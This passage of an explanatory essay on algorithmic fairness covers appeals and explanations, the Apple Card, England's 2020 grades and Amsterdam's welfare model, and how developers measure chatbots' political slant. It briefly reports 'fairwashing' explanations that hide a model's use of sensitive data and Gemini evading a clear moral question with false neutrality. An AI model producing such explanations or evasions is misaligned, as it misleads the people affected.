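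The fall in appeals could be good or bad, depending on which appeals the explanations prevent. An appeal is the litigant's version of an override, and it's useful when the ruling was wrong. Suppose 100 people lose in court, 20 of them wrongly. Without explanations, 60 of the 100 appeal, including 12 of the 20. If explanations prevent a quarter of these appeals regardless of merit, 45 people appeal, including nine of the 20. The court is spared 12 hopeless appeals, but three more wrong rulings go unchallenged. If explanations deterred only people whose cases the court had decided correctly, they would be an improvement. An average drop in people's intention to appeal is consistent with both possibilities.

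### Explanations that mislead

In the biography experiment, the two versions with explanations made the same recommendations and the same errors, but their fairness ratings differed by a full point on a five-point scale. Both explanations were honest. A deployer that wanted to mislead people would have more options, because an explanation usually simplifies the system and whoever produces it has some choice over what it shows.

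Schoeffer and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers built explanations that hid a model's use of sensitive information, for example by pointing to an innocent-looking factor that correlates with it. This is called "fairwashing". They also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, in which explanations with no information about the system could produce about as much trust as real ones.

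An explanation can mislead even when nobody intends it to. The charts in the university experiment accurately showed what the model used, but readers who didn't know which colleges were women's colleges couldn't see what that meant for women. A person who receives one explanation of one decision can rarely tell whether it is accurate, let alone whether it leaves out something important. To check, they would need access to the system or to many of its decisions.

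### Reasons that people are entitled to

One reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to explain a decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting litigants contest decisions. Doing so helps correct errors, and it respects litigants' dignity. On the second view, a court that won't give its reasons wrongs the litigant even if the ruling is correct and an appeal would be hopeless, so a finding that explanations don't improve decisions wouldn't justify withholding them.

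This seems right, and it fits the role of respect in the Dublin study. But it sets a higher standard for explanations than good ratings do. Respecting people requires giving them the real reasons, even if a plausible story would be enough to make them feel fairly treated, because a comforting false account keeps them from objecting to what actually happened.

An explanation also has to address what people want to know. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need to know a system's purpose and the values behind its use, as well as how it weighs its inputs. Before their main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a loan refusal. Twenty-eight named the factors or their weights, which a good explanation could help with. Ten objected to the use of AI, a concern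 that listing the weights would not address.

Researchers still don't know how much people value fair procedures for their own sake. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) sets out to test this with job applicants. It predicts that they will value an independent bias audit less than human involvement, an appeal or the right to opt out, because an audit doesn't re-examine individual applications.

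### What a rise in ratings can tell a deployer

Suppose our lender adds reasons to the refusal letters it sends to a random half of refused applicants, and that half rates its fairness a point higher than the other half does. The lender can conclude that the new letters caused the difference, and probably that they made people feel better informed or more respected. That is a real benefit, even though the lender still refuses the same people.

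A fall in fairness ratings could be a good sign. The workers who learned that Nolan's race had determined his prediction were right to rate the prediction as less fair, and an explanation that kept their ratings high would have served him worse.

To find out whether the letters make decisions fairer, the lender has to look at what applicants do after receiving them, for example by comparing how many from each group appeal after the old and new letters, and how many of those appeals succeed. If the new letters mainly discourage hopeless appeals, the success rate should rise. If appeals fall and the success rate stays the same, the letters are probably putting off people with good cases too.

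## Three deployments where audits and public judgment disagreed

Most of these experiments used invented cases, but three public disputes involved real decisions: credit limits on the Apple Card, exam grades in England and welfare checks in Amsterdam. Each system had a favourable audit at some point, but many of the people it affected, or their representatives, rejected it.

### Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. People applied on their iPhones, and a statistical model assessed them, so they could start spending within minutes. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy and made the lending decisions, so it was the deployer.

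In November 2019, customers accused the bank that issued the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than men. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through neutral rules with unequal effects.

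The Department used regression, which in its simplest form estimates an equation like this:

credit limit = a + b × woman + c × credit score + d × income + …

Here "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so b is the average difference in limit between women and men who match on everything else in the equation. If the bank had given women $500 less than men with the same finances, b would have been close to −500, and with so many applicants the Department would almost certainly have detected the difference.

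But a regression can't detect a disadvantage that works through the characteristics it holds constant. Suppose a bank gives a $10,000 limit to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $4,000 to everyone else. If 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have such a mortgage, men get $7,600 on average and women get $6,400. In a regression that includes the mortgage, b is zero whether or not having a mortgage helps predict who will repay. If it doesn't, the rule gives women an average limit $1,200 lower than men's for no good reason.

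The Department didn't publish b, the characteristics it held constant, or the average limits for women and men, so outsiders can't tell how large a difference its controls removed. It also didn't report error rates, such as the share of creditworthy women the bank refused. An average across all women could also hide a penalty on married women alone, unless the Department tested for one separately.

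Married couples made the best-known complaints. The software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He lived in a community property state, and New York isn't one, so the couple's applications were presumably not in the data that the Department analysed. He also complained that customer service couldn't explain the difference and that new cardholders had to wait six months for a higher limit. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a tenfold difference between his limit and his wife's. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* quotes his complaint that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction".

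Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files, raised the wives' limits to match their husbands', and scrapped the six-month wait. In June 2020 it began inviting some refused applicants to follow steps, such as paying off overdue debts, that would lead to approval. Apple also began explaining on its website what data the bank used.

When the Department asked about the individual complaints, the bank could account for every decision by factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples wrongly believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. Spouses typically had different credit scores, and in some couples only one was named on the mortgage. These differences explain the limits without any rule against women. But a regression holds characteristics like these constant, and the Department acknowledged that credit histories can carry past discrimination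 into present decisions.

The customers had better grounds for complaining about how the bank treated them. US law required the bank to explain refusals but not low credit limits, and the New York State Department of Financial Services found failings in transparency and customer service. The department thought a quicker review of credit terms "would have provided consumers with a greater sense of fair treatment".

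### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which universities use to choose students. Teachers instead submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then had the exam boards adjust the grades with a statistical model.

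Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that the model predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade in each subject. It started with the school's past results in that subject, then adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' pupils. The teachers' rankings helped determine who got which grade.

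Suppose the model predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds for a class of 20. The teacher thinks four pupils deserve an A, but the pupils ranked third and fourth get a B, however well they would have done in the exam. At a school with better past results, where the model predicts four As, an equally able pupil ranked fourth gets an A.

The model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, based on current and past entries, because no statistical model can predict reliably for so few people. Teachers tended to grade optimistically, so this usually helped those pupils. Private schools generally teach smaller classes, so their pupils probably gained most.

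Ofqual had a fairness argument for adjusting teachers' grades. Some schools had graded more generously than others, so accepting every teacher's grade would have penalised pupils whose teachers were strict. It would also have raised the share of A-level entries awarded an A*, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%.

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, for which it had real exam grades. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. Being within one grade is a loose standard for someone who needs an A for a university place and gets a B. Teachers had not ranked the 2019 pupils, so the test couldn't measure how many more errors their rankings would introduce.

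Ofqual also compared the 2020 grades across demographic and socio-economic groups and reported "no evidence that this year's process of awarding grades has introduced bias". The results for poorer pupils depended on which grades were compared. According to Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020), the share getting C or above fell more among poorer pupils than among others when the model replaced the teachers' grades. But Ofqual pointed out in *Annex Q* (2020) that at A and A*, the adjustments were larger for better-off pupils.

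The results caused an outcry because the model had lowered about 40% of A-level grades. Since 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, roughly nine in ten of these reductions must have been by a single grade. Pupils objected that the model had based their grades on their school's record instead of their own work, and that they had never had the chance to prove it wrong in an exam.

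Politicians also worried about inequality between groups. In a statement included in a set of released emails (John Dickens, Schools Week, 2021), the Labour Party cited Scotland, where a similar process had cut disadvantaged pupils' results at more than double the rate of their better-off peers'. Labour also asked for an accessible appeals system.

Ofqual's group comparisons could not address the pupils' main complaint. If a model graded 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys, and in each group gave 100 pupils one grade too low and another 100 one grade too high, the average error would be zero for both groups. A comparison of averages would find no disparity, although 400 pupils would have the wrong grade. The pupils graded too low could lose university places, and the higher grades given to others of the same sex would not make up for that.

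An auditor could have tested part of the complaint by comparing error rates for strong pupils at schools with weak past results and equally strong pupils elsewhere. Even if the rates had matched, a pupil could still have objected that other people's past grades were the wrong basis for hers.

The government withdrew the calculated grades within days. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that each pupil received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. No grade fell below the original result, but the change brought back the differences between generous and strict schools that the model was meant to remove. This unfairness was much harder to see because pupils with strict teachers had no lowered grade to complain about.

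Later that year, Schools Week reported that Ofqual had found no evidence that poorer pupils had been disadvantaged. No later analysis could show which pupils had deserved better grades, because the exams never took place. Ofqual acknowledged this, writing "We will never know" about pupils who thought they would have done better in an exam.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model screened welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. Being flagged could have serious consequences even for applicants who had done nothing wrong, since investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, catch a larger share of incorrect applications and avoid bias.

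The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as their assets and previous benefits. It didn't use gender or nationality. The city had trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn any bias in how caseworkers had labelled those cases.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the project with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

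| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three metrics and against Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose the third metric, false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

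That choice does not account for how many applicants in each group gave no cause for investigation. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. If the city had cut the false positive share to 13.7% for both groups, the model would still have wrongly flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who gave no cause for investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who gave none. The non-Dutch rate is higher because a smaller share of that group gave no cause for investigation.

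To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong, and the model's existing tendency to flag parents wrongly increased.

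Unlike most deployers, the city also tested its caseworkers. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city therefore reported in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contains that claim, although it now lists the model as out of use.

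The city's Participation Council, which had up to 15 members and included benefit recipients and their advocates, had already objected. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the project, according to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk, objected to the use of so much personal data, and saw too little democratic control. It also called the model "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of the *MIT Technology Review* article.

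The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the nationality bias could leave bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women. Other reviewers, including the consultancy Deloitte, had approved the project.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The journalists found that it flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

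The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance, partly because the sources disagree about the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would leave no direct comparison, while the *MIT Technology Review* article describes a person reviewing the same applications.

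On bias, both accounts could be right. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a rate about 22% higher for women. The 95% interval for the ratio of women's rate to men's would run from about 0.93 to 1.62, so chance could explain the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the interval would run from 1.02 to 1.47 and just exclude equal rates. A reversal like this is a good reason for concern, but a pilot of this size might not show whether it would last.

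In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The team had wanted to test it for about another year. The city council confirmed his decision the following April.

The journalists' later analysis explains part of the failure. More than half the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. So the city probably set the threshold for flagging real applicants too low, which it could have fixed easily. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The journalists' data also had limits, because privacy law required the city to run the tests itself, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

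Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this troubling. He has a point, because stopping a biased system helps applicants only if its replacement is better.

### What the objectors got right and wrong

The Apple Card customers were probably wrong about the main fact that the regulator measured. They inferred sex discrimination from a few striking cases, and a much larger comparison didn't support that inference. The Department could have persuaded more of them by publishing its full results, including the average credit limits for women and men. But it could also have had to defend a large gap between those averages that its controls explained.

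Pupils in England had a different objection, to what their grades were based on, and a better equality analysis would not have addressed it. Ofqual would have had to change that basis or give pupils a real chance to show that their grades were wrong.

In Amsterdam, the measurement was sound enough for the data the city had, but it did not hold when the model was used on new applicants. The Participation Council deserves only limited credit for predicting this, because it warned of discrimination in general, and such warnings often come true. The journalists had results for eight overlapping groups. If an auditor made eight independent comparisons of groups that the model treated identically, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. The council's objections about privacy and proportionality didn't depend on the bias tests.

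These disputes therefore call for different responses. Goldman Sachs needed to give reasons and review limits faster, whereas Amsterdam needed to keep measuring after launch. An appeal might have helped many pupils in England but probably would not have won over Amsterdam's welfare recipients. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and left their basic rejection of AI unchanged.

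Regulators have begun to recognise the limits of bias tests. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Weerts advised the Netherlands' human rights institute that assessing bias may not be enough to judge the risk of discrimination, and that a regulator should also look at the wider context.

### Why three disputes can't give a rate

These cases are well known because audits and public opinion conflicted, so they don't show how often such conflicts happen. Suppose that audits and the public disagree about 100 of 1,000 deployed systems, and that journalists cover 50 of those disputes but only 10 of the other 900 systems. A reader would see disagreement in 50 of 60 stories, or 83%, when the true rate is 10%.

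News coverage also misses many disagreements of the opposite kind, where an audit would find a disparity but nobody complains. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could easily have remained one of these.

Even a random sample of three deployments would give only a very rough estimate of how often audits and public judgment disagree. If they disagreed in all three, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 29% to 100%. A proper estimate would require a random sample from a list of deployed systems, with both an audit and a survey of affected people for each sampled system, including those that nobody had complained about.

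## How chatbot developers measure bias that users perceive

The error rates in a lending or hiring audit depend on a true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. An auditor can similarly count a chatbot's wrong answers to questions about drug doses or tax deadlines and compare groups of users. But no later outcome will show whether a chatbot correctly answered "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" People on both sides of that question also use the same model, so its developer can't rely on a standard that all its users accept.

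Some researchers measure bias by asking people whether an answer seems slanted. Developers have published a different kind of test, in which they describe what a balanced answer looks like and have an AI model check answers against that description.

### Asking Americans which way an answer leans

Perceived political slant is how far people judge an answer to lean towards one party or ideology. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how the researchers Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured it. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans.

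Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that respondents compared pairs of answers and judged which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. They made 180,126 judgments, about 18 per person. The researchers averaged these into a slant score for each model, with negative numbers indicating a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

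An average can hide disagreement among users. Suppose each judgment counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican slant. A model would score −0.17 if 17% of judgments were −1 and the rest were 0. It would get the same score if 50% were −1, 33% were +1 and the rest were 0, but then users would disagree about the slant, and moving the answers either way would annoy some of them.

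On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. The parties mostly agreed on the direction of the slant, with Republicans seeing a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Some of these slants were tiny, since the overall averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

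Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Respondents now rated Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning, although Musk has vowed to make it politically neutral. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant as higher in quality. This suggests that people don't simply want a chatbot that agrees with them. But the same respondents judged both slant and quality, so someone who disliked an answer for another reason might have called it slanted as well as poor.

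Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tried instructing the models to be neutral. The new answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", and one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty debate. Respondents found the new answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better arguments and how much from cautious wording. A developer that tracked only perceived slant could add cautious wording without improving the arguments.

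### Having a model grade the answers

Hall considers surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly. An automated test is much cheaper to repeat whenever a developer changes its model.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded". A model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

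- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did, so a model's slant depends partly on the user and how they word the prompt.

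OpenAI also applied the method to ordinary ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. The rate among political responses could be much higher because, as OpenAI acknowledges, few people ask politically slanted questions. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of political responses were biased.

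Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides, such as asking for an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair for even-handedness, meaning whether both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Separate scores measure how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

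Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions it uses on its website, which include instructions on political even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any such instructions. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

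| | Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 30 direct questions | About 500, with five slants per topic | 1,350 pairs from opposing sides |
| Judge | More than 10,000 Americans | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main score | Average perceived slant | Severity of bias, from 0 to 1 | Even-handedness, as a percentage |
| Direction of slant in the main score | Yes | No | No |

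Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. A model may not detect a slant it shares, and in his research models' ratings often differed from people's. He also doubts that the public would trust a company's grade for its own product. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's test, because GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the top-scoring models. Anthropic's grader scored two competitors slightly higher than Claude, which is some evidence that it didn't favour Anthropic's own model.

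Anthropic also checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But when most answers pass, graders can often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree 82% of the time. People may also disagree because their politics differ, in which case a more consistent grader would miss disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

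In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the models used as graders didn't always apply the same standard of even-handedness. Their ratings differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Grok scored near the top of Anthropic's test, yet Hall's respondents rated it the most slanted major model at about the same time. Both results could be correct, because most of Anthropic's prompts ask for a task, such as arguing for a position, while Hall's study used questions about what should be done. A model can write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour gun control when someone asks for its view. A developer that wants to know how its chatbot comes across needs to test both kinds of request.

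All of these models are more than a year old. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of newer models' answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, but never only a right-leaning view. The summary omits how the newspaper classified answers, so these figures can't show whether the models have become more or less slanted since 2025.

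### Changing only the user's name

Developers can test for some kinds of bias without asking people whether an answer seems biased. They send the same request many times, changing only the user's name, and compare the answers. OpenAI has tested ChatGPT this way. Developers don't need an agreed correct answer for this test, because they are looking only for differences caused by the name.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men with identical qualifications ask a chatbot what salary to request, giving their names. It suggests $78,000 to the women on average and $82,000 to the men, with a standard deviation of $15,000 in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about $2,700 to $5,300, so the developer can be confident that the names matter. But if one woman and one man compared their answers, hers would be lower only about 57% of the time, assuming roughly normal variation,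 so neither would have much reason to suspect bias.

Comparing a chatbot's answers to users with different names can reveal differences, but someone still has to decide which ones are unfair. For example, a chatbot might guess a user's first language from their name and suggest a suitable dictionary. The users concerned are well placed to judge whether this is helpful or presumptuous. The comparison also misses problems in answers that are the same for everyone, such as poor advice on salary negotiation or political slant.

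### When users see prejudice

Salary gaps affect trust when people can see them. Petzel and Sowerby (2025), in *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, ran three preregistered experiments in which participants viewed exchanges with ChatGPT that either were unbiased or contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women rated language models as more trustworthy after seeing the unbiased exchanges. This higher trust statistically accounted for a greater intention to use such models, but only in these groups.

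White Americans, by contrast, were more likely to intend to use the models when the prejudiced answers matched their implicit racial biases, which are associations people may hold without endorsing them. Men were also more likely to intend to use the models when the answers matched their implicit gender biases.

As in the loan games, overall figures could hide one group's reaction. If a visible salary gap reduced use by five percentage points among women and raised it by five among an equal number of men, total use wouldn't change. This is one reason to be cautious about using perception as a target.

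Outside an experiment, most people who ask a chatbot for salary advice see only the figure it gives them, so bias may do little to reduce their trust in the model.

### Neutrality as a condition of federal contracts

Political slant has become a commercial risk for chatbot developers in the United States. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that set two principles for the large language models federal agencies buy. The director of the Office of Management and Budget then told agencies how to apply them (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*).

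The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts or can readily access them.

New contracts for these models must include terms on both principles, and vendors must give users a way to report answers that violate them. Depending on how it plans to use a model, an agency can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

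The memo therefore allows for both perceived and measured bias, but it doesn't specify a metric, a pass mark or what to do when the two conflict. For example, a vendor could submit an even-handedness score of 95% while an agency's staff sent in many complaints. The rule on intent is also hard to apply, because neither a survey nor a test of answers can show whether the developer intended a slant or the model picked it up from its training data.

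The principles still apply. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on them in May, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance in October (Harper, 2026). Vought's memo will expire in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, also tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that criticised its drafts. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that the standards were vague and that models which generate probable answers can't guarantee accuracy. The Alliance asked for a requirement to make commercially reasonable efforts instead, 商傳媒 reports.

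GSA released the final clause, effective 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, describes the clause's aim as safeguarding government data. Agencies' duty to include neutrality terms comes from Vought's memo and doesn't depend on the clause.

### Accurate answers that seem slanted

A vendor could find it hard to satisfy both federal principles, because an accurate answer can still strike people as slanted. Hall accepts this, and told Harrison that some facts or principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. He added that people might even hear a plain "I'll just tell you facts" tone as bias.

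Aiming for neutrality can also make an answer worse. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's meme tweets had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the answer. Hall uses the example to argue that a model should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

One-sided framing and selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct", as OpenAI puts it. Respondents in the 2025 survey saw a left slant in an Alibaba model's argument that the death penalty should be abolished because it allows no second chance. A fact-checker could have passed the answer, since an execution can't be reversed. But it left out victims' families and the question of deterrence, so a supporter of the death penalty could reasonably complain.

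The reply is convincing for questions like that one, which depend mainly on values. Hall chose contentious topics with no clear right answer. Democrats also saw a left slant, which makes it less likely that respondents were simply rejecting unwelcome facts. The argument is weaker for a topic like tariffs, which the survey also covered. Whether a country should have tariffs depends partly on values, but who ends up paying them is an empirical question, and a well-supported answer may suit one party better.

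Developers can separate the two problems by asking people what made an answer seem slanted. If people name a missing argument, developers can check whether the answer should include it. If they object only to a statement that is true and relevant, developers have no good reason to remove it, even if removing it would improve the slant score.

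## Whether metrics, experience or both should decide

When an audit and a survey conflict, lenders and public agencies could go by the metrics, go by the experience of the affected group, or require both. Chatbot developers face a similar decision. A developer that keeps a true statement in an answer, knowing that users will rate the answer as slanted, has decided that perceptions shouldn't be decisive.

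### The case for metrics

Someone who wants deployers to go by metrics can argue as follows:

1. A disparity can wrong people who never notice it.
2. A deployer should therefore rely on the evidence that best reveals wrongful disparities.
3. Fairness metrics reveal them better than people's ratings do.
4. So when the two conflict, the deployer should go by the metrics.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the 140 reliable payers refused in group B miss out on loans whether or not they hear about the 80 refused in group A.

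The third premise also has good support. An applicant would have to follow about 200 reliable payers from each group to detect the lender's gap, and her own fairness rating depends heavily on whether she got the loan. But Binns and colleagues point out that early research on human decisions found that people could think a decision just even when it went against them.

Ratings can also rise while the system stays the same. Binns and colleagues warn that some styles of explanation might inflate people's sense of justice by playing on their cognitive biases. A deployer can also make itself look good by publishing only its best metrics, but an outsider who has the counts can recompute them and ask about the rest. Ratings are also hard to compare between groups, because two groups that both give an average rating of 4 may not mean the same thing by it.

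### Getting used to bad treatment

Another reason to distrust ratings, from the philosophy of welfare, is that people's circumstances can shape what they want. In *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, Elster asks why satisfying such wants should be the test of justice. His example is La Fontaine's fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Yet a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in doing so. Elster calls wants like the fox's adaptive preferences.

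LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, describes how Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the idea of adaptive preferences. Sen rejected happiness as a measure of wellbeing because a person who is hungry, homeless and ill can still score highly after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies". Nussbaum argued that injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit deform people's preferences. Her *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) includes the case of Jayamma, an Indian brick-kiln worker who did heavier work than the men for less pay and accepted this as the way things were.

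A fairness rating expresses a judgment rather than a desire, so applying this argument to ratings requires the further assumption that people judge fairness by what they have come to expect. An applicant who has known only refusals, for example, can call another refusal fair even though she wants the loan as much as ever.

Research on speech recognition gives this assumption some support. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, questioned 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson whose dialects speech recognition systems often handle badly. Many knew that the developers hadn't had them in mind, but blamed themselves anyway. A participant in Tucson said that it wasn't the user's fault, but also described always wondering "what am I doing wrong".

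Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and seemed the most accepting. When the technology failed, 36% of them stopped using it, compared with 80% in Tucson (20 of 25 people). A company that judged fairness by how many users it lost would conclude that it served the Gulf Coast best. Liang and Wassink didn't measure how often the systems misunderstood each group, so that conclusion might be right.

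Other results suggest that adaptation is only partial. About 81% of participants still expected the technology to understand them at least three-quarters of the time, and 54% reported that it excluded their culture, ethnicity or race.

Robeyns recommends caution in diagnosing adaptation, citing the philosopher Serene Khader on how outsiders may mistake a practical constraint for a state of mind, or a sensible trade-off for resignation. For example, a driver may put up with a poor voice assistant because her hands are on the wheel, without having learned to like it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further, arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the test should be how the person who has the preference appraises it.

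If people adapt to bad treatment by lowering their standards, a deployer has reason to doubt high ratings from people it may have treated badly, but not low ones. Complaints therefore deserve more attention when they come from people with low expectations.

### Someone has to choose the metric

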